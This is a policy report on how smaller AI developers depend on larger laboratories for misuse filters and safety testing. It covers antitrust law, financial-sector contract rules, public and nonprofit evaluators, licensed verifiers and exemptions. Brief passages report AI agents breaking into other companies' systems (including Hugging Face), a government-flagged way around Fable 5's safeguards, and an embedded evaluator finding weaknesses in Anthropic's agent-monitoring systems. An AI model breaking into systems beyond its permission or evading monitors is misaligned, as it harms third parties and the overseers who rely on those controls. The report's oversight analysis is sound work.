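| Misuse filter on every request | The developer must replace the filter, restrict the model or withdraw it | At once |
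| Shared night watch | Nobody answers alarms after hours | The same night |
| External tests | The launch waits for another tester, or for a long enough search | At the next release |
| Borrowed tests for internal use | The developer's staff must build their own | At the next large change to the model |

If a developer has told the AI Office that its model's risks are acceptable with a particular filter in place, it can't simply switch the filter off and keep selling. A company that loses an ordinary software supplier, by contrast, can often carry on with a slightly worse product. The supplier of a cheap filter may therefore have more power over the developer than the supplier of something much more expensive.

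### Three interruptions in 2026

Cursor is a coding tool whose users can choose among several companies' models. SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. OpenAI says in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that its contract let it cancel for a limited time after a change of control, and that it gave the longest notice the contract provided. Cursor got 76 days' notice for existing models, but OpenAI withheld future models immediately. The company said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because other Musk companies had broken them.

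Cursor's users kept their access after 12 November because OpenAI extended it that day without naming a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool, now called Grok Build, offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, and that the agreement strengthens protections on how people may use the models' outputs. OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind.

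This dispute had nothing to do with safety services, and Cursor was far better placed than most small companies would be. Its co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of its user traffic and that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). A developer whose only tester or filter supplier had the same right to cancel would be in a much weaker position. Small AI companies often sell themselves to large ones, and a buyer could acquire a model without the safety services that made it lawful to sell.

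The suspension of Claude Fable 5 came without notice. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. It understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but thought the demonstration it had seen showed only minor weaknesses. Fable was back by 1 July with a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026).

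National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order behind the suspension the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Fable was a general product, but a developer that used it to grade test answers or screen customers' requests would have lost that service within an evening. The developer could have switched to one of Anthropic's older models, which stayed available, but only after regrading a sample of old answers, because two models may mark the same answer differently. European developers have particular reason to worry because the order was aimed at foreigners and most of the larger laboratories are American.

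Only the summer's pauses in testing directly concerned safety work. After the Irregular incidents, Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for "several weeks" and briefly stopped its internal ones. By 31 August it had resumed the external tests and moved about 150 product engineers to security, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Diario TI's *Anthropic frena las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that Anthropic also asked outside testers of its less protected models to isolate test environments from the internet by default, check the settings before every test and watch the model in real time.

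Anthropic paused tests of its own models, so no smaller client is known to have lost a test. But a laboratory that tested other companies' models in a faulty environment would have to stop those tests too, and it would probably assign its best people to its own problem first. A smaller developer can't sensibly demand that testing continue in an environment the tester considers unsafe, so it can at most ask for a place in the queue when testing resumes.

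A laboratory's plans for its own models can also limit the help it gives a smaller developer. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by six weeks or more to improve its safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delayed release, while SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes delayed training. Either way, the specialists a smaller developer might want to hire are probably busy until January.

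### Terms against building competing models

A provider may also cut off a developer for breaking its terms, which a company that builds general-purpose models can easily do. OpenAI's complaint about xAI concerned distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Musk admitted in court that xAI had done this with OpenAI's models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). OpenAI says xAI has similar terms.

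Clauses of this kind are common among the large laboratories, but they vary in scope. Some only bar customers from training competing models on the outputs, while others bar any use of the service to build a competing product. The table shows how each kind would probably apply to safety work, though the exact wording of a contract could change the answer.

| Safety use of the provider's model | If the terms forbid training on outputs | If the terms forbid building a competing product |
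|---|---|---|
| Grade answers in a test for dangerous abilities | Probably allowed | Unclear, because testing is part of development |
| Screen customers' requests while the developer's model runs | Probably allowed | Doubtful, because the screening is part of the product |
| Label data to train the developer's own misuse filter | Depends on whether a filter counts as a competing model | Doubtful |
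| Write sample refusals for safety training | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| Score answers as a reward during training | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden |

Grading can easily turn into training. Suppose the provider's model marks 10,000 answers from the developer's model as safe or dangerous. The developer is only measuring its model if it just reports the marks to the AI Office, but it is training on the provider's outputs if it uses the marked answers to teach its model to refuse more often. A conscientious developer that finds a problem will want to use the answers to fix it.

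Providers have a decent reason to ban both safety and capability training, because they can't easily tell from outside whether a million graded chemistry answers are being used to train a model to refuse dangerous questions or to do chemistry. But a blanket ban denies smaller developers one of the cheapest ways to make their models safer. A smaller developer should therefore get written permission that lists each safety use, specifies whether the results may be used in training, and sets a maximum volume.

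Building on a downloaded model can bring political risks, even though nobody can switch the model off. Cursor built one of its own models on an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. Two US House committees included Cursor in an investigation, and the company told them it would explore phasing out Chinese models. The committees have recommended a national effort to build open-weight models that would include lawful access to advanced American models for training, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*.

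### When safety cooperation breaks competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most cooperation between competitors under the "rule of reason". They ask whether the cooperation is reasonably tied to a legitimate aim, and whether the companies arranged it to protect themselves from competition. A sincere safety motive doesn't settle the matter, because a well-meant agreement can still keep competitors out.

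In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a gas burner maker could not get a seal of approval from the industry association's laboratory, and gas utilities refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The company said that its competitors influenced the safety tests and that the association did not apply objective standards. The Supreme Court let the claim go ahead. A smaller AI developer could make a similar argument if several laboratories agreed on a safety test, applied it unfairly to the developer's model and persuaded cloud companies not to host models that failed.

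Most of the arrangements described so far are far from that. Laboratories can usually agree on how to run a hacking test, or share warnings about attacks, as long as they don't discuss prices or launch plans. An agreement not to release models above some level of ability is riskier, because it directly limits what customers can buy. Laboratories that agreed on what to charge smaller developers for tests, or agreed not to test a particular competitor's model, would have very little defence.

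American companies lack official guidance on the cases in between. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including the "safety zones" for projects the agencies would normally leave alone. The agencies began an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and took comments until May. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, written soon afterwards, reported no replacement. One research group, ICLE, proposed protecting joint research by companies with up to 25% of a market. That would help two small developers share a test, but several of the largest laboratories working together would probably exceed the limit.

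Project Glasswing, a consortium that Anthropic set up to find security flaws in critical infrastructure, is one of these uncertain cases. Its members share technical information and get access to Mythos Preview, a powerful model that other companies can't use. According to AI Central, an April analysis in ProMarket argued that this arrangement could violate Section 1, and noted that AI companies have a record of overstating security risks to justify limiting access.

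The defence is that a model good at finding flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so defenders should get it first. People outside the consortium also benefit when its members repair software that everyone uses. This argument was strong in the spring but weakened in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, which shares an underlying model with Mythos 5 but has more safeguards. Anthropic evidently thought that a protected version was safe enough for the public. It can still justify keeping the unprotected version for vetted defenders, but denying outsiders every version would be harder to justify.

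A smaller developer doesn't need Glasswing to meet any duty in the EU code. If it is left out, it may have weaker security than its competitors, but it can still lawfully release a model. It would have a much stronger complaint about being left out if Glasswing's members also controlled the tests it needed.

In the United States, a laboratory acting alone can usually legally refuse a client. The exceptions mainly concern monopolists. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a company that owned three of the four ski areas at Aspen and had ended a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth. But in 2004 the court described that case as at or near the limit of antitrust liability. A smaller AI developer would have to show that one laboratory had monopoly power over testing, which would be difficult while several laboratories and specialist firms offer it.

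A smaller developer should look at who owns its suppliers. Microsoft holds roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to AI Central, and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic. If a laboratory and a cloud company that owns part of it both refused to supply the developer, the developer would want to know whether they had decided separately.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids anticompetitive agreements, and Article 102 forbids abuse of a dominant position. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors give European companies the kind of advice that American ones lack. Lawyers usually say that a joint standard is normally safe if anyone affected can help write it, the procedure is open, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. A group of laboratories that wrote a testing standard in private and kept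 the tests to themselves would fail to meet most of these conditions.

The EU's Court of Justice has made it difficult to force a dominant company to share what it built for itself. In *Bronner*, decided in 1998, a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The court held that the publisher could refuse unless the network was indispensable and the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the newspaper. The network was not indispensable, because the newspaper could also be sold through shops or by post, even if that was less convenient. Under the same test, a larger developer could refuse to provide tests to a smaller one that could get them elsewhere, even if more slowly and at a higher price.

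The court took a different approach in a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, a system that puts phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to make it work with an app for charging electric cars. Because Google had designed the system for other companies' apps, the court held that the refusal could be an abuse even if the system was not indispensable. Google could still refuse if the app would endanger the system's security. A dominant laboratory that advertised a testing service to everyone might therefore have to justify turning away a competitor, while one that tested only its own models would be judged by the *Bronner* rule, which is harder for a competitor to meet. This gives laboratories a reason not to offer such a service.

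### Do safety rules entrench the large laboratories?

Some critics think the rules protect the large laboratories. In a later commentary, AI Central argues that audits and evaluators placed inside companies require lawyers and compliance teams that small laboratories can't afford and large ones can. It points out that OpenAI called for mandatory national rules and dropped its opposition to four California bills after its agents broke into another company's systems. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned in Tom's Hardware against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, found it suspicious that American companies were asking for a slower pace just as cheaper Chinese models were taking their customers.

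Von Thun and Loke both accept that the companies' fears are partly genuine. Some of the companies' actions, including Anthropic's delay of its own model, also cost them money. But Johnson reports that Anthropic also urged the federal government to pause AI training, and a pause that applied to everyone would keep the leading companies ahead. The companies' motives are therefore a poor guide to judging these laws, and the effect of each law is easier to check.

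Size thresholds largely spare small companies in California, as defenders say, but not in the European Union. In the earlier budget, the example company's tests cost $1.7 million, or roughly 7% or 8% of its annual turnover. A laboratory with $20 billion in revenue could spend ten times as much and use less than 0.1% of that revenue. The example company would also pay a competitor up to $600,000 if it hired one to do the external tests.

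Von Thun nevertheless cites the AI Act as a better model, because it doesn't let companies decide what counts as safe. That is a reasonable argument about who should write the rules, but of the laws in force, the Act also places the heaviest burden on small developers with large training runs.

Defenders also say that severe risks are no smaller when the developer is small. This argument supports the EU's decision to ignore turnover, but it undermines the case for revenue thresholds. It also supports basing duties on what a model can do, whereas the EU threshold measures compute. A small company may therefore have to pay to test a model that is much less capable than ones anyone can download.

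AI Central argues, less convincingly, that developers of open-weight models can't accept evaluators inside the company because they have no central organisation. That may be true of a loose group of volunteers, but Mistral AI and Meta have offices and employees. None of the laws in force described earlier requires embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has accepted voluntarily. California's new framework for independent AI audits, which Governor Newsom signed into law in September, could affect small companies more, depending on who has to commission an audit.

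Small developers may have more to fear from informal decisions than from statutes. In June, while Fable 5 was unavailable, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued that the US government had in effect begun to license frontier models without telling anyone the requirements. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also seemed to be limited to a few American companies at the government's request, and predicted that officials would keep refusing general releases until they had a safety standard. That prediction was partly wrong, since Fable returned within weeks and OpenAI launched Astra in September. Even so, a company of 60 people has to rely on published rules because it can't call officials to ask what they want, as a large laboratory can.

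## What should a regulator require, and what are the alternatives?

Banks depended on a few technology suppliers long before AI developers did, and financial regulators have written detailed rules about this dependence. A small bank may run its payments on Amazon's servers, but if the payments stop, the regulator holds the bank responsible. AI regulators could borrow much of this approach, although they would be protecting far fewer companies.

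### What financial firms must do

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. Under Article 28, a firm that buys technology services remains fully responsible for its legal duties. It must keep a register of its contracts for these services and, before signing one for an important function, consider how easily it could replace the supplier.

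Article 30 lists the terms that a contract needs. They include a description of the service, a way to recover data if the supplier goes bankrupt, help during incidents, and minimum notice periods for ending the contract. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also contain:

- measurable performance targets;
- a duty to warn the firm of anything that could seriously affect the service;
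- emergency plans that the supplier has tested;
- rights for the firm and its regulator to inspect and audit the supplier;
- a transition period in which the supplier keeps working while the firm moves elsewhere.

The firm needs an exit plan for each of these services, and it must test the plan.

The European financial supervisors also oversee the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named 19, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. They can demand documents, inspect premises, make recommendations and fine a supplier that refuses to cooperate. They can't force a supplier to follow a recommendation, but national regulators can make financial firms stop using the supplier as a last resort.

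American bank regulators set less detailed requirements. In joint guidance from 2023, three agencies told banks that hiring another company does not reduce their own responsibility, and described how to choose, monitor and leave a supplier. The Bank Service Company Act also allows the agencies to examine companies that do certain work for banks. But the guidance does not make any list of contract terms compulsory, so a small American bank has to negotiate more of its own protection.

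There is little evidence on how well this works for small firms. The US Treasury reported in 2023 that a concentrated cloud market left banks, especially smaller ones, with little power to negotiate. European supervisors ran a trial of DORA's contract registers in 2024, and only a small minority passed every data check, so the paperwork was hard for firms of all sizes. DORA lets firms with fewer than ten staff rely on an independent auditor appointed by the supplier, but a company of 60 would be too large to qualify.

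Compulsory terms probably help small firms more than the reliefs do. A bank with 60 employees can't persuade AWS to rewrite its contract, but no European bank may lawfully buy a critical service without the terms in Article 30 of DORA. DORA covers more than 20,000 firms, so the large cloud companies drew up standard contract additions for financial customers. But the EU's AI code may give full safety duties to only a handful of small companies, and a larger provider could stop serving them rather than offer similar terms.

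### A test for AI arrangements

The table adapts the financial rules to AI safety work. Two of its conditions matter more for testing models than for processing payments: the developer must see the raw results, and someone at the developer must be able to stop a release. The last column assumes that the example company rents its cluster on standard cloud terms and employs one evaluation specialist, and that an unconnected laboratory does the external tests for $600,000 and promises only a written report.

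| Condition | What the regulator would check | The example company today |
|---|---|---|
| Named tasks | A record of who does each task and who accepted the arrangement, as with inherited controls | Partly meets it: the cloud company divides security work only in general terms |
| Raw results | A right to transcripts, settings and logs, with copies for ten years | Fails |
| Authority to stop a release | A named executive who can hold the model back, whatever the contract with the tester says | Meets it on paper |
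| Notice periods | Four hours for a suspected incident, and at least three months before a service ends | Fails |
| Audit rights | Access for the developer or an independent reviewer, and for the AI Office | Fails |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | No payment that depends on the result, no shared ownership, and limits on what a competitor may do with what it learns | Partly meets it: the laboratory owns no shares but may use what it learns |
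| Rehearsed response | A joint exercise with the host in the past year | Fails |
| Tested substitute | A trial with a second evaluator and a second host | Fails |

The three months are based on how long it takes to replace a tester. A public search takes 20 business days and testing takes another 20, for a total of eight weeks. That leaves about five weeks to negotiate a contract and give the new testers access. The 76 days' notice that OpenAI gave Cursor would have left less than three weeks.

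Two of the five failures would be cheap to repair. A second evaluator could send three people for five days to repeat a few tests, for $37,500. The company could also check that its model runs at another host. Eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each would hold the 400 gigabytes of weights, and renting them for a day would cost about $400. A night-time exercise would take a few people's time. Raw results, audit rights and long notice periods would be harder to get, because a larger provider has to agree to them.

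A regulator could publish standard clauses and require large companies that sell safety services to offer them. A rule that bound only the developer would penalise the company with the least power to change the contract. But a provider that faced heavy duties for testing one outside model might decide to test none, so the regulator should make only a few terms compulsory. The most useful would be raw results, prompt notice of incidents and a transition period.

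The regulator should also follow DORA and apply the full test only to critical services. A developer that shares a literature review with nine others needs little more than a record of who wrote it. An arrangement to supply a misuse filter should meet all eight conditions, because the model may have to go offline without the filter.

### Public institutes

Governments already employ people who test AI models. The EU's AI Office may help small companies with external evaluations, but some companies may hesitate to invite their own regulator to look for problems, even though it will see the results anyway.

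The UK's AI Security Institute has published Inspect, free software for building and running evaluations. The example company could use it to save some of its engineers' time, but would still need specialists to choose the tests and interpret the results. The institute's own testers work mainly on models from the leading laboratories.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also concentrates on large companies. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reported that CAISI had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. She doubts its independence, partly because it calls itself industry's main contact point in government. Its future is also uncertain. A draft bill from June would have formally authorised CAISI and funding of $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great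 American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress must pass one law to authorise the money and then another to provide it.

CAISI's predecessor once planned a testing arrangement better suited to small companies. *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announced that developers of any size could have the data company Scale AI test their models once and share the results with a network of government institutes. A single test that several governments accepted would save a small company much repeated work. The institute has since changed its name and purpose, so a developer should ask whether the offer still stands.

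### Nonprofit evaluators

METR is the best-known nonprofit that tests frontier models. It had 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Its funding has grown much faster, from $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 to about $71 million in commitments raised in six months by August 2026 (CNBC, 2026). METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. Hiring is therefore probably a tighter limit than money now. Hatheway notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

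External tests of one model take 240 working days in the earlier budget. METR's fifty staff, each working 220 days a year, could supply 11,000 days a year. Testing one model from each of ten smaller developers would use more than a fifth of that. If the EU threshold covered 200 models, as the code's drafters feared it might, testing each of them once would take 48,000 days, more than four times METR's annual capacity. METR also specialises in testing what AI agents can do on their own, so a developer would need somebody else to test for biological risks.

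METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but laboratories give it access to their models and free tokens to run them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR is therefore less dependent on laboratories than a firm that relies on fees, though it would struggle to work without their cooperation. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists further conflicts of interest for small evaluators that do charge, such as staff who still own shares in a former employer or hope to work for a company they are assessing. It cites Enron, whose auditor also earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud.

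### Industry pools and public computers

Smaller developers could also found an evaluator together. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded and killed someone at a German brewery in 1865. The association became the first of the TÜV inspection companies. Oil companies later shared spill equipment in a similar way.

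Ten developers that each needed 240 days of testing a year could jointly employ about 11 full-time specialists. At the $1,500 a day assumed for a company's own staff, each developer would pay $360,000 a year, compared with $600,000 for outside testers. The saving depends on keeping the team busy, and members that finished their models in the same month would have to wait their turn. A pool could also stay small enough to avoid most problems under competition law, provided that members didn't use it to discuss prices or launch dates.

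It is uncertain whether the pool would count as independent under the EU code. If each developer paid a tenth of the cost and none could dismiss the testers, the pool would depend little on any one developer, but it would still depend on the group, which would share an interest in lenient tests. An outside board and some public money would make the pool more credible.

Publicly funded compute would help small developers much more with training than with safety duties. The EU lets start-ups and small companies apply for free time on public supercomputers, and the US government has run a pilot that gives researchers computing time. In the earlier budget, free compute would save the example company only about $200,000 of $1.7 million. By making training cheaper, it could also create more small companies that need testers.

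| Substitute | Access for a smaller developer | Independence | Cost to the developer | Capacity | Standing under the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office support | On request, with no guarantee | High, though it is also the regulator | Unclear | The code's chairs wanted 100 safety staff in 2025 | Recognised, but discretionary |
| UK institute | Tools for anyone, tests mainly for leading laboratories | High | Tools are free | Large for a public body | Tools support internal tests; its own tests would probably count as external |
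| CAISI | Agreements with five large developers | Government body with close industry ties | Unclear | $100 million a year proposed | Its tests would probably count as external |
| METR and similar nonprofits | Rare so far | Good, but they need laboratories' cooperation | Often no fee | METR has fewer than 50 staff | Probably external |
| Pool of smaller developers | Members only | Depends on funding and control | About $360,000 a year | 11 specialists for ten members | Uncertain |
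| Public compute | By application | Doesn't affect it | Saves up to $200,000 | Varies with each call | Supplies only one of the things that tests need |

None of these alternatives could replace paid testing for every smaller developer next year. The most practical combination for the example company is probably free public tools for its internal tests and a shared team for its external ones, with a larger laboratory as a backup.

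### Licensed and registered verifiers

Legislators have tried to increase the supply of trustworthy evaluators through official approval. The FRONTIER Act, which the U.S. House of Representatives received in July, would have the Commerce Department license evaluators as "independent verification organizations". Applicants would submit their methods, their staff's qualifications and a plan for keeping up with new technology, and show that they were independent of the AI industry. The independence requirement would presumably exclude a laboratory that sells tests to its competitors, and METR might have to explain the free tokens it receives.

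A licensed verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it was fixing any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the fixes were adequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The verifier could hire specialists for part of the work but would remain fully responsible for it.

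The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. A victim would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, so the injured patients in the hospital example could not sue a licensed verifier for a careless test. That removes one reason to test thoroughly, but a firm that does nothing except verification would still take seriously the threat of losing its licence, which the government could revoke if a model the firm had approved turned out to carry unacceptable risk.

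Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that helped draft the bill, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than a legislature can rewrite a testing rule. The argument is sound as long as somebody can tell good methods from bad ones. Researchers interviewed in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) doubt that today's tests show much about how a model will behave outside the test setting. A licence could make weak tests look more reliable than they are.

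California chose a voluntary scheme. The new law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for approving verifiers. Verifiers may charge market rates, but no payment may depend on the result. The criteria also call for verifiers to have no operational or management dependence on the company they assess. This is narrower than requiring independence from the whole industry, so a competing laboratory might qualify. According to CIO Dive, a second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency.

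SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a verifier. A small company might still want one, because a court hearing a claim about harm from its model must treat a proper audit as relevant, though not conclusive. The agency must try to accept reports companies have prepared for similar rules elsewhere, so the example company might reuse some of its European work.

The largest companies will probably take most of the verifiers' time. Under the federal bill, only very large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed verifier. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 1 January 2028 (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). These companies will need continuous or yearly work, while a smaller developer may want one set of tests and then nothing for a year. The federal rewrite may add to the demand because, according to Lau and colleagues, it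 would require audits of AI systems that help build new models.

The newsletter Amuse on X compares the danger to a city where three firms inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months to get. It recommends that verifiers publish their waiting times and give written reasons for rejections, and that developers be allowed to take valid evidence from one verifier to another. The last proposal would help the example company most, because the company could change testers without paying for the same work twice.

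A regulator could also require verifiers to reserve time for smaller developers. If five verifiers with 40 specialists each set aside a tenth of those specialists' time, that would supply 4,400 working days a year, enough for about 18 sets of external tests. This would cover the 5 to 15 companies that the EU code's drafters had in mind, but not hundreds. Specialist licences would add to the supply. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation with endorsements for particular subjects, so a small group of virologists could qualify without also having to test for cyberattacks.

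### Evaluators inside the company

Some risks depend on how a company works, which an outsider can't see by querying its model from a distance. An embedded evaluator gets much the same access as an employee to staff, documents and internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March 2026, an employee of the nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The evaluators could not query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

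Charnock and colleagues recommend that such assessments run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive details but not embarrassing findings, and unresolved problems would go to the board. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to embedded evaluators but had yet to settle the practical terms. CNBC reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture for some of the work and says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Two employees OpenAI dismissed in the autumn believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

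At $2,500 a day, a permanent evaluator working 220 days a year would cost a small company $550,000, almost as much as the example company's external testers. An evaluator who divided the year among ten developers could spend 22 days at each, at a cost of $55,000 per developer. Charnock and colleagues accept periodic visits to frontier laboratories only as a temporary measure, because the laboratories' systems change too quickly for visits to be enough. Visits may be enough for a company with one large model, whose systems change more slowly.

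In a few days at a company of 60, the visitor could find out things that a test report can't show, such as whether anyone reads the transcripts, who can delay a launch, and whether the host has the right telephone number. The visitor would also learn almost everything about the company's plans before visiting nine possible competitors. Strict confidentiality terms would help, but some developers would reasonably prefer an evaluator who doesn't visit their closest rivals.

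### The case for exempting smaller developers

A regulator could avoid most of these difficulties by exempting smaller developers, as American states mostly do. Testing costs the example company 7% or 8% of its turnover, and if its model is weaker than one that anyone can download, the tests prevent very little misuse. They also take up the time of specialists who could be examining more dangerous models. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote in September that federal rules should target a handful of well-funded laboratories, according to Amuse on X.

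Exemption would also limit the power of large companies over small ones. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that AI rules should target only work that could cause serious, irreversible harm, and should avoid concentrating power in a few companies. They are writing about AI that automates AI research, but both principles count against making a start-up buy permission to launch from a competitor.

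However, an exemption does not make a dangerous model safer. Suppose that testing, and the decisions based on it, would reduce the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one in 600. That would save about $1.7 million on average, which equals the example company's whole testing budget. A reduction of that size is plausible for a model more capable than anything criminals can download, whoever built it. A size exemption also puts careful small companies at a disadvantage, because those that test voluntarily pay for it while less careful competitors do not.

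Exempting weak models makes more sense than exempting small companies. The EU code already exempts weak models from its security requirements, and a regulator could also exempt them from external tests if they score clearly below a fixed set of downloadable models. The regulator would have to choose models it considered acceptably safe, or one reckless release could exempt other developers from those tests. Exempt developers should still run their own tests and report incidents, because a model that is poor at virology can delete a customer's files as easily as a better one.

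For small companies whose models are too capable for that exemption, a government could pay for the external tests. One set of tests costs about $655,000 in the earlier budget, including compute. Testing one model a year for each of 15 companies would cost about $10 million, a tenth of what the June draft would have authorised for CAISI. The companies would no longer choose or pay their own examiners, which would make the results more credible. With 200 models the cost would rise to $131 million, and the government would have trouble finding enough people to run the tests.
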